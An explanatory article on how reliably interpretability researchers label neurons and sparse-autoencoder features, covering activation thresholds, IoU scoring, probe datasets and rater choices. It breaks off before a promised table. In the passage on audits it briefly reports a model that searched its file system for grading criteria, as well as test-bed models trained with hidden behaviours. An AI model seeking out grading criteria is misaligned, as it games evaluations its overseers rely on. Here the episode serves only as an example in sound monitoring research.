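# Measuring the reliability of neuron and feature labels across thresholds, datasets and raters

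## How units in a network are labelled and what reliability means

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute, try to work out what individual numbers stand for. When they think they know, they attach a short label such as "dog" or "legal text". The label is a claim that the number is high when the input contains a dog or legal text, and low otherwise. A second researcher who used other photographs, or asked other people to judge them, might have chosen a different label for the same number. Measuring how often that happens, and which choices cause it, is like checking whether two examiners would give an essay the same mark.

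### Neurons and features

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function, and outputs one number, its activation. An image network often applies the same neuron at every position in the image, and researchers label the resulting map of activations, called a channel, as one unit. In a language model, a neuron produces one activation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

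A neuron is easy to label if it responds to one concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts. Its examples include "a dog" and "words of praise", though it adds that a network may use concepts for which people have no word. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, so no short label fits them.

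Much recent work therefore labels something other than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite one layer's activations as a combination of a few items out of a large stock. If $x$ is the list of activations in the layer, the SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where $z$ has at least as many entries as $x$, and $\sigma$ is typically a function that turns negative values into zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term rewards an accurate copy of $x$. The second charges for activity in $z$, at a price set by $\lambda$, so that for any one input nearly all entries of $z$ are zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. An SAE may have tens of thousands or even millions of them, according to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), and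 the hope is that each one answers to a single concept.

Training doesn't name an SAE's features, so its output is a list of index numbers and values. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that tools of this sort "don't speak for themselves". Somebody has to find out what each numbered feature responds to.

Labelling a feature is the same task as labelling a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for any part of a network that gives a single number for an input. A unit can be a neuron, a channel, an SAE feature, or a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. When a channel gives a map of values, researchers either keep the value at each position or pool the map into one number by taking its average or maximum.

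### The labelling procedure

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, specify every step of their procedure for labelling units in image networks. They start with a probe dataset, the inputs on which they record each unit's activations. They used Broden, a set of photographs that annotators had marked up, mostly pixel by pixel, with more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes.

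Next they set an activation threshold for each unit, the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. The threshold turns the unit's map for each photograph into a mask, the region where the unit is active. They compare this region with the regions that annotators marked as "lamp", "wheel" and every other concept on the list, using intersection over union, the overlap of two regions divided by the total area they cover. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label.

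Every unit has a highest-scoring concept, even if the match is poor, so Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for that concept only if the score exceeds 0.04. They also point out that a unit may respond to something sensible that is missing from Broden. The unit will then score badly or get the label of the closest concept in Broden.

Other methods don't use a list. The researcher collects the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and shows them to a labeller, who describes what they have in common. The labeller may be a person, but people can't write millions of descriptions by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses a language model. These free descriptions also need to be scored. A rater can judge whether the description fits a set of inputs, or a scorer, a language model that sees the description, can predict where the unit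 will be active. Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring descriptions on inputs the labeller didn't see, since a description can fit the examples it was based on and little else.

They also supply a notation that covers both routes. Take a probe dataset of $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The activation vector $a$ lists what the unit did, so that $a_i$ is its activation on $x_i$. For each candidate label $t$ a concept vector $c_t$ lists where the concept occurs. Its entry for $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and it may be an annotator's yes or no, the fraction of raters who saw the concept there, or a model's estimate. When the activations come per pixel or per token, the vectors have one entry for each of those instead. A scoring rule $\mathrm{sim}(a, c_t)$ measures how well the two vectors match, and the label is the candidate that maximises it over a set $C$:

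$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t \in C}\ \mathrm{sim}(a, c_t)$$

Some scoring rules first use the activation threshold to turn $a$ into ones and zeros, while others, such as correlation, use its raw values. With free descriptions, $C$ is everything the labeller might have written. Nobody searches that set for the description that maximises the score, so the label depends instead on how the labeller tends to describe things.

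Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) point out in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* that the formula leaves out sampling variation. The researcher wants the similarity between unit and concept over the whole population of inputs, but estimates it from a sample of $n$ inputs. Another random sample from the same source gives a different estimate and sometimes a different best-matching concept.

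A small example from Oikarinen and colleagues illustrates the choices. Six photographs show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the two dogs and the cat, and the candidate labels are "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal". By intersection over union, "dog" scores 2/3, because three photographs activate the unit or show a dog, and two of them do both. "Cat" scores 1/3, "animal" scores 3/6 and "pet" scores 3/3, so the label is "pet", the highest-scoring candidate. To extend their example, suppose the activations are 5.0 and 4.5 for the dogs, 2.0 for any cat and under 0.5 for the other animals, with the threshold at 1. Each row of the table below changes one choice and keeps the rest the same.

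| Choice | What changes | Best label | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (starting point) | Nothing | "pet" | 1.00 |
| Activation threshold | 3 instead of 1, so the cat no longer counts | "dog" | 1.00 |
| Probe dataset | Photographs from an animal shelter, three dogs and three cats, all above the threshold | "pet" and "animal" tie | 1.00 |
| Draw | Five of the six photographs, without the cat | "dog" and "pet" tie | 1.00 |
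| Scoring rule | Share of the active photographs that show the concept | "pet" and "animal" tie | 1.00 |
| Labeller | A list of candidates without "pet" | "dog" | 0.67 |
| Rater | Someone who counts the monkey as a pet | "pet" | 0.75 |

A larger dataset would reduce the effect of an unlucky sample, but not the effects of the threshold, the list of candidates or the rater's idea of what counts as a pet.

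### Label, score and ranking

When the rater in the table counts the monkey as a pet, the label stays the same but its score drops to 0.75. Raising the threshold to 3 changes the label but leaves the score at 1. The label and score can change independently, so a researcher who has checked that one is stable knows little about the other.

Measuring many units gives a third result, their ranking by score. Suppose three units score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on one dataset. If each scores 0.2 lower on a second dataset, the ranking stays the same. If they instead score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 on the second dataset, the average is still 0.6, but a different unit ranks first. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the three results with different tools. It compares written labels by a computed similarity of meaning, since two labellers seldom choose the same words.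 For scores, it measures how much of the variation comes from stable differences between units, and for rankings, how much the sets of top-scoring units from two runs overlap.

People who search a public directory depend mainly on the label. Neuronpedia (2026), an open platform for exploring the insides of AI models, lets people search over 50 million features and other vectors by the meaning of their explanations. Google PAIR, a research group, published a map that readers can also search by label. It covers the 16,384 features in one SAE from Gemma Scope, a collection trained on Google's Gemma models. A search for "deception" returns the features whose labels mention it. It misses any feature that responds to deception but got another name because of the examples its labeller happened to see, and the reader can't tell that the feature is missing.

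Audits rely on labels in the same way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a test bed of language models trained to have hidden behaviours, which an AI agent tries to find. One of the agent's tools lists the most active SAE features at each token with their explanations, and the agent has to form its suspicions from those explanations. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar use on transcripts from training. Researchers matched SAE features to a list of concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then flagged transcripts on which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for grading criteria while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. A reader's interpretation of that episode depends heavily on whether the label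 is correct.

The same system card describes steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes. They chose some of the features to steer based on what they thought the features meant. Steering provides a check on labels that a search does not, because a badly labelled feature may not produce the behaviour its label suggests.

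Researchers often compare a new SAE design with older ones by how highly a language model rates the labels of their features (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*), and hardly anyone reads the labels themselves. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, includes a measure of this kind, in which a language model labels randomly chosen features. For such a comparison, individual scores can vary as long as the averages are stable. A researcher who wants the ten best features for closer study also needs the ranking to be stable.

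### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result despite changes in conditions that should not matter. Validity is the degree to which it captures what people say it captures. Yan and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between stability and faithfulness, and describe a case that shows why one does not guarantee the other.

Yan and colleagues warn about unfaithful labels with the example of a network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. An explanation traces the network's decision to a neuron labelled "lung opacity", but the neuron responds to markings specific to a hospital. Such a label can also be stable. Suppose the hospital that marks its films also treats the sickest patients, so that nearly all marked films show opaque lungs and nearly all unmarked films show clear ones, and suppose nobody included "hospital marking"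 in the list of candidate labels. Every new sample from the archive then gives "lung opacity", radiologists agree about which lungs are opaque, and the threshold can change considerably without changing the label. The error is detectable only with films where markings and opacity don't occur together, such as marked films of healthy lungs.

Van der Ben and colleagues study only reliability, reasoning that a label has to be reliable before anyone can claim it is valid. If a unit is labelled "dog" on one sample and "legal text" on the next, either one of the labels is wrong or the unit responds to both and neither label fully describes it.

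The standard for a valid label depends on the claim being made. For Oikarinen and colleagues, a label should approximate the function from inputs to activations, so that a reader can tell which inputs make the unit active and which do not. For Barez and colleagues, turning a feature up or down should also change the network's behaviour in a way that fits the concept. A label can meet the first standard and fail the second, for instance if the rest of the network does not use the unit.

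The definition of reliability also leaves the researcher to decide which conditions should not matter. The draw clearly should not matter, but the dataset might. As van der Ben and colleagues point out, a feature that scores well on one kind of text and badly on another may simply be specific to the first kind. The threshold is also hard to choose, because nothing in a neuron's continuous range of activations marks where firing begins. For an SAE feature, the obvious threshold is zero, but that treats the faintest response the same as the strongest.

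## Activation thresholds, pass marks and scoring rules

Network Dissection uses two cut-offs. The activation threshold determines where in an image a unit counts as active, and moving it can change the unit's label, for example from "horse" to "brown". The pass mark then determines whether the highest-scoring label scores high enough for the unit to be called a detector, so moving it can't change the label. The scoring rule is a separate choice, and some popular rules give a wrong label the same score as the right one.

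### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Bau and colleagues treat each unit as if it were a crude program for outlining things in photographs, and measure how good its outlines are. The threshold for unit $k$ is the value $T_k$ for which

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

over all positions in all of Broden's photographs taken together. Since the threshold is a quantile of the unit's own activations, a unit with large activations and a unit with small ones are active over the same share of the dataset.

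The map is coarser than the photograph. Bau and colleagues enlarge it by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values, and mark every pixel at or above $T_k$. Call the marked region in photograph $x$ $M_k(x)$, and the region that shows concept $c$ $L_c(x)$. The score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

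Both sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so the result is a single ratio rather than an average of per-photograph ratios. A close-up of a horse therefore counts for more than a distant one. The sums skip photographs that were not annotated for the concept's category. This is necessary because Broden combines several older datasets, and photographs from a texture dataset, for example, have no objects marked.

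Broden's categories are very uneven. It has 584 kinds of object, each in 491 images on average, but only 11 colours, each in 59,250 on average. People outlined the objects, and a program gave every pixel one of the 11 colour names.

### The ceiling on intersection over union

Suppose the unit is active on a share $p$ of the pixels that enter the sums, the concept covers a share $q$, and the two overlap on a share $o$. Then

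$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{o}{p + q - o}$$

The overlap can't be larger than the smaller region, so $o \le \min(p, q)$, and the fraction grows as $o$ grows. Putting in the largest possible overlap gives

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

A unit reaches this maximum when one region lies entirely inside the other, and it scores 1 only if the regions are also the same size.

At $p = 0.005$, a concept that covers 10% of pixels can score at most 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, even if the unit is active only on that concept. At a looser threshold of $p = 0.10$, the same concept can score up to 1, but a concept that covers 0.5% of pixels can score at most 0.05. The threshold therefore limits which sizes of concept can score highest, whatever the unit responds to.

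If the unit's activity were independent of the concept, the overlap would be about $pq$, so the score expected by chance is about $pq/(p+q-pq)$.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Ceiling, unit active on 0.5% | Chance score, unit active on 0.5% | Ceiling, unit active on 10% | Chance score, unit active on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
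| 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.071 |

For any fixed $p$, the chance score rises with the size of the concept. A unit that fires at random therefore tends to get the largest concept on the list as its label.

### Looser and tighter thresholds

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a journal version of the method, tried active shares from 0.25% to 4% on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. Fewer units got object labels below 0.5%, because the smaller masks missed some objects. More units got labels for colours, textures and large regions above 0.5%.

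Zhou and colleagues also followed two units across the whole range of thresholds. At the usual threshold, one responded to paintings and the other to horses. At loose thresholds, the best label for both was the colour brown. The researchers conclude that both units are broadly sensitive to brown and that only a tight threshold reveals what is distinctive about each.

The ceiling predicts much of this. Eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so an average colour covers about 9% of them. When the unit's active area grows from 0.5% to 4% of pixels, the ceiling for an average colour rises from 0.055 to 0.44, while the ceiling for an object that covers 0.5% of pixels falls from 1 to 0.125. A switch from "horse" to some colour is therefore likely for any unit, but the ceiling doesn't determine which colour. Brown scored higher than blue and green, so the label carries some information about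 the unit's weaker activations.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, labelled 100 random units from image networks trained on scenes, setting the threshold at the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of activations. Their labels were short logical formulas, such as "street OR bridge", built from up to three concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT. As the threshold fell, the share of colour labels rose and the share of object labels dropped. When they repeated the test starting with the weakest activations above zero, they got a different mix of categories.

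La Rosa and colleagues considered the explanation that larger masks simply match larger concepts, and rejected it for three reasons.

As a unit's mask grows, its IoU with a small concept should rise faster than its IoU with a large one, but only until the active region is as large as the small concept. If the active region covers a share $p$ of the total area and the concept covers a smaller share $q$, the overlap can't exceed $q$. The union keeps growing with the mask, so the IoU ceiling, $q/p$, falls. For a unit that is active everywhere, IoU equals $q$.

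They also point out that colours and objects have similar average areas, yet the two categories moved in opposite directions. But IoU pools the whole dataset, so a concept's size depends on how many images it appears in as well as its area in each. Broden's average colour appears in about 120 times as many images as its average object, so with equal areas per image it would cover about 120 times as much of the dataset.

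Their comparison of the strongest 5% of activations with the weakest 5% is much better evidence, because both give masks of the same total size and so the same ceilings. If the labels still fall into different categories, mask size can't fully explain the difference. Weak activations may represent other concepts, as La Rosa and colleagues believe, or they may represent little and get their labels by chance.

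### Labels for five ranges of activation

La Rosa and colleagues examined the weaker activations by using k-means clustering to sort each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then finding the best formula for each range. They call the method Clustered Compositional Explanations. When they used ten or fifteen ranges instead of five, many labels repeated across ranges, and fewer than 30% were new.

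La Rosa and colleagues also ran the method on untrained networks, whose units can't have learned any concepts. The labels were formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", and a few of them recurred across many units. They call these default labels, meaning the labels the search returns when activations are random. The chance formula predicts them, because an OR of colours that each cover a large area covers an even larger one.

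The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a trained network that sets negative activations to zero. The last column shows how often the network's prediction changed when they blanked out the activations in that range.

| Range of activations | Average IoU of the label | Units with a default label | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
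| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The highest-scoring labels are the least meaningful. Average IoU falls from 0.27 to 0.09 as default labels disappear, so a researcher can't compare the scores of two activation ranges without allowing for their sizes. La Rosa and colleagues report an average IoU of 0.15 over the five ranges, against 0.08 for formulas fitted only to the top 0.5% of activations, and note that the two ranges with the weakest activations raise the five-range average.

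In a DenseNet-161 layer that keeps negative values, the default labels moved to the middle of the scale. The third range, which contains the values near zero, had default labels for 95% of units, compared with 5% for the lowest and highest ranges. So labels became uninformative near zero, whether or not zero was the bottom of the scale.

In ResNet-18, the third and fourth activation ranges have almost no default labels, which supports the view that units respond to different concepts at different activation levels. One unit's labels all involved streets, in increasingly specific settings as activation rose. Another had labels for a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of 128 units had unrelated labels somewhere in the five ranges. They warn that this count is subjective, and it must also depend on how they treated the default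 labels that nearly every unit has in its weakest range.

Mask size may still account for part of the pattern. K-means doesn't produce ranges of equal size, so the ceilings differ from one range to the next. If the stronger ranges contain fewer pixels, one would expect labels to drift from general concepts such as "sky" to specific objects. La Rosa and colleagues also saw that weaker activations tend to surround the object that stronger ones pick out. Interpolation could produce such a border around any peak, because the enlarged map falls off gradually. The unit with the windmill and the closet is harder to explain by size, since neither concept is a more general version of the other. The effect on predictions shows that the network uses activations in every range, but not that the labels for those ranges are right.

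A cleaner test would give every range the same number of pixels and compare each label's score with its chance score. Until someone runs that test, the sweep is good evidence that strong and weak activations differ, but less convincing evidence that weak activations have their own meanings.

### Where to put the pass mark

Bau and colleagues write that changing the pass mark from 0.04 changes how many detectors each network has but not the order of the networks, so their qualitative results don't depend on the exact value. In the journal version, the order is ResNet, with the most distinct concepts detected, then DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

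The stable ranking of networks is much more reassuring for someone comparing networks than for someone studying unit 138. A unit with an IoU of 0.05 counts as a detector at one pass mark and not at the next, even if ResNet stays ahead of AlexNet at both. The stable ranking is also not evidence about the effect of the activation threshold, which can change the labels.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the 0.04 IoU threshold surprisingly low and criticizes Bau and colleagues for not explaining it. He notes that even the best units they show reach an IoU of only about 30%. He also points out that 37 units in ResNet count as detectors of "airplane", which gives little reason to think that the network stores one concept in one unit.

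The ceiling partly answers this criticism. For a concept that covers 10% of pixels, a unit needs about 81% of its active pixels on the concept to reach 0.04. For a concept that covers 0.5%, it needs only about 8%, though that is still about fifteen times the overlap expected by chance. A single pass mark is therefore strict for large concepts and lenient for those about as large as the unit's active region. If the researcher loosens the activation threshold to 10%, a concept that covers 10% of pixels will pass by chance alone.

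In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) checked three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in their networks. They found the photographs that activated each unit most in ImageNet, a large collection sorted by object. For one unit, none of the top 60 photographs belonged to the bus class. None of the three units reached 75%, a standard that earlier researchers had used for object detectors. The comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection because it uses a different dataset and judges whole photographs instead of regions, and a street scene filed under another class may well contain a bus. Even so, these results are probably worse than a reader would expect from a unit labeled "bus detector".

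Later researchers have often kept the original numbers. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) uses both the top 0.5% activation threshold and the 0.04 overlap pass mark. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) uses a pass mark of 0.2. A user draws a region on a scan, and the program highlights units whose activation maps overlap it by more than that amount. The user then looks at each unit's top images before labeling it. The higher pass mark isn't necessarily stricter, because it applies to one scan and one hand-drawn region, where the two areas being compared may be much closer in size than they are across a whole dataset.

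### Thresholds for SAE features

For SAE features, the usual threshold is zero, since the encoder sets a feature to exactly zero on most inputs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the automated interpretability score in SAEBench, which uses this threshold. A language model writes a description of the feature from examples, then predicts whether the feature is active in each held-out sequence. The score is the share of correct predictions, regardless of how strongly the feature activates.

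The choice of activation threshold can greatly affect how well a label fits when the label is based on the strongest examples. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 sequences. The strongest 100 are all legal text, but only 200 of the other 900 are. A labeller who sees the top examples writes "legal text". With a threshold that keeps the top 100, the label fits every active sequence. With a threshold of zero, it fits 300 of the 1,000. Both figures are correct, but the first covers only the feature's strongest activations.

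*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) uses a higher cut-off, keeping only activations above a set value and then dropping features with fewer than four active contexts. The paper describes the cut-off as a trade-off between the number of interpretable features and their quality. At a cut-off of 15, two standard designs each yield over 1,000 interpretable features, while a third, Crosscoder, yields about 200. But Crosscoder combines activations from several layers, and the paper cautions that the same cut-off may underrate it. An activation of 15 may not mean the same thing in two different SAEs. A quantile cut-off avoids that problem. The audit of training transcripts described earlier used one, flagging peaks above the 99th percentile.

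Raising the cut-off in this way excludes weak activations without testing whether the label fits them. Researchers could easily apply La Rosa and colleagues' approach to SAE features by labelling each feature's weak, middle and strong activations separately and running the same search on an untrained model to find the default labels. However, La Rosa and colleagues' results come from image networks, and SAE training pushes most activations to zero. The weak activations that remain may therefore be more informative than those of an ordinary neuron, or they may be leftovers from an imperfect reconstruction. Neither of the 2025 papers on SAEs determines which explanation is correct.

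### Recall, precision and the "pets" unit

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring a label, drawn partly from 19 earlier studies. Their framework, NeuronEval, describes any evaluation by its scoring rule, its source of concept labels, its probe dataset, and whether it works on whole inputs, pixels or tokens. This lets them change the scoring rule and keep everything else fixed.

Recall and precision are two of the simplest scoring rules, but researchers use the names differently. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that show the concept. Their precision is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit. Gale and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of the concept, so they swap the two definitions.

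The unit from the earlier example, which is active on two dogs and a cat out of six animals, shows what each rule misses:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other labels. Recall ties it with "animal", which is too broad, and precision ties it with "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow.

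Real units can look very good by one of these rules and bad by the other. Gale and colleagues describe a unit in AlexNet for which 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly show monarch butterflies. A researcher who looked only at those photographs would call the unit a butterfly detector, even though 95% of the 1,241 butterflies in the test set activate it less strongly, including 72 that don't activate it at all. When Gale and colleagues instead chose the threshold that best balances butterflies found against false alarms, over 99% of the photographs above it showed something else. Butterflies are so rare in the dataset that even a modest error rate on the other images produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

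A high activation rate on images of the labeled concept can be just as misleading. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) tests labels from an automatic method, CLIP-Dissect, on new images, and counts a neuron as active when its activation exceeds 80% of its maximum. One neuron labeled "dresser" was active on 95% of dresser images but also on 66% of the others. Another, labeled "dining", was active on 7% of dining images and 50% of the rest.

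Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) raise a different problem in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*. Researchers often use the same rule to choose a label and then to score it. The paper criticizes this use of IoU with formula labels. For one unit, IoU rose from 0.049 to 0.169 as the formula grew from a single concept to a list of sports grounds joined by OR. Across four networks, three-concept formulas had higher IoU than single concepts for at least 99.8% of units. This result is almost guaranteed when the search can add a concept whenever doing so raises IoU.

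Makinwa and colleagues propose detection accuracy as an independent check. It is the share of images containing the concept in which the unit's active region touches it. By this rule the single concept scored better than the longer formula for 56% of units in ResNet-18 and 38% in AlexNet, reversing the original result for those units. But detection accuracy is a form of precision, so it doesn't penalise a label for being too narrow. Longer formulas are mostly lists joined by OR, which are broader, so some of the preference for single concepts comes from the rule itself. When Makinwa and colleagues used detection accuracy to choose the labels, 438 of 512 units got a single concept. The scores also tracked the network's accuracy on the relevant images less closely.

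### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the "pets" example into two tests that any scoring rule should pass. Both tests start from the correct concept vector $c_t$, which here contains only ones and zeros.

In the missing-labels test, they change each 1 to 0 with probability one half. The result imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled, to imitate a label that is too broad. If $n$ is the number of inputs and $\|c_t\|_1$ the number of 1s, each 0 changes with probability

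$$\frac{\|c_t\|_1}{n-\|c_t\|_1}$$

The score should drop in both cases. Scores under every rule run from 0 to 1, and a drop counts only if it exceeds 0.001. A rule passes if the score drops for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. The tests cover real units from vision and language models, and simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

Suppose a perfect simulated unit is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, always at the same strength, and the correct label covers exactly those 100. The table gives the scores when the label misses 50 of them, and when it instead also covers 100 other inputs.

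| Scoring rule | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |

Recall fails the extra-labels test because it excludes inputs on which the unit is inactive, so a label can cover any number of them without lowering the score. On real units, the recall score dropped in 0% of cases.

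AUC, the area under the ROC curve, uses the inactive inputs too. It is the probability that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. The extra labels here fall on 100 of 99,900 inactive inputs, about 0.1%, so AUC hardly changes. The same test would produce a large drop for a unit that is active on a third of the inputs. AUC therefore fails particularly on rare concepts, and SAE training encourages features to be rare. Accuracy has the same weakness in both directions, because on nearly all inputs the concept is absent and the unit is inactive, and any label is correct on those.

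Five of the 18 rules passed: IoU, the F1-score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Two were borderline and 11 failed. One of the rules that failed was the difference between the unit's average activation with and without the concept. This difference barely changes when labels are missing, for the same reason that AUC barely changes when there are extra labels.

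Even correlation failed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues changed how they picked the inputs. Several well-known studies of language models save money by scoring a label on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. With 25 of each, adding extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of real units, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling. In the example above, only about 1 in 40 samples of 25 random inputs would include any of the extra labels, so the score would usually depend on the top inputs alone, much as recall does.

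Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same result when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, which are closer to the overly broad labels people choose. They present the tests as a minimum, and a rule that passes can still have other faults. Cosine similarity, for instance, changes if you add a constant to every activation.

### Scoring without an activation threshold

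IoU passes both tests but still needs an activation threshold, whereas correlation and cosine similarity use the raw activations and don't need one. To see whether this helps, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concepts they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where training assigns each unit a class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs outscored the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

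Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. IoU reached 0.81 and recall 0.67, even though the researchers had tuned the thresholds on a separate 5% of units. They suggest that converting activations to ones and zeros loses information, and that no single threshold suits every unit. But using raw activations is not enough by itself. Spearman correlation, which replaces the values with their ranks, scored 0.09 because most of the ranking concerns inputs with neither the concept nor any real activity.

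The test has a limitation for studying hidden units. A final-layer unit has one correct concept and is trained to respond strongly to it, so there is little doubt about what its weaker activations mean. The "pets" unit is closer to a hidden unit, whose weaker activations are harder to interpret. If the "pets" unit's activations are 5.0 and 4.5 for the two dogs, 2.0 for the cat and 0 for the other animals, the correlation is 0.94 for "dog" and 0.90 for "pet", so the label is "dog". If the cat's activation rises to 3.0, the correlations become 0.87 and 0.96 and the label becomes "pet".

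Although nobody chose a threshold in this example, the cat still begins to count at some activation level between 2.0 and 3.0. The correlation formula determines that level, which depends on the other activations in the dataset. Correlation is still the better default for comparing many labels, given its results on known units. But it summarises all the activations in one number that depends mostly on the strongest ones, so a researcher who wants to know whether "dog" also describes the weak activations has to score those separately.

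## Changing the probe dataset

Changing the probe dataset can change a unit's label even when the threshold, scoring rule and labeller stay the same. In one image classifier, this happened to about half of the units tested. The label may change because the new dataset has a different list of concepts, the same concepts in different proportions, or inputs that make the unit respond in a way the old ones didn't.

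### Vocabulary, frequency and coverage

A method that picks labels from a list can only return concepts that annotators marked in the dataset. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares ADE20k and Pascal, two of the collections that make up Broden. ADE20k has the labels "autobus" and "plane" where Pascal has "bus" and "airplane", so a unit that responds to buses can get a different label from each dataset while responding to the same thing.

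Frequencies matter even when both datasets use the same list. Suppose a share $q_c$ of images show concept $c$, the unit is active on a share $h_c$ of those images, and it is active on a share $p$ of all images. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{h_c\,q_c}{q_c + p - h_c\,q_c}$$

The response rate $h_c$ depends on the unit, the base rate $q_c$ depends on the dataset, and $p$ depends on both. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k, while chairs have 13.5% and 16.7%. Suppose a unit is active on half of all dog images, a fifth of all chair images and nothing else, and no image shows both. On Pascal, "dog" scores 0.41 and "chair" 0.14. On ADE20k, "dog" scores 0.07 and "chair" 0.20, so the label changes from "dog" to "chair" even though the unit's response rate for each concept is the same.

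In Network Dissection, changing the probe dataset can also change the activation threshold, because the method sets the threshold from the unit's activations on that dataset. A dataset with few dogs lowers the threshold of a dog unit, so weaker activations exceed it.

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) varied only how common each colour was in the probe data, keeping the model and the list of concepts fixed. Standard methods ranked green as more important than red for the model's prediction, or the reverse, depending on the mix of colours. These methods explain predictions rather than single units, but they also match a model's outputs to concepts in a dataset.

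New data can also reveal behaviour that the old data missed. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes an SAE feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It activates mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", and doesn't activate on "coffee" alone. Novels in which people drink cups of coffee would make the label look right, while a report on coffee prices might not activate the feature. Testing on the second dataset would teach the researcher something new about the unit, which a change of names or frequencies does not.

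### One scene classifier and two image datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. They compared the labels of 123 neurons that passed the 0.04 threshold on both datasets, all from the layer before the output. The table gives the labels for six of these neurons.

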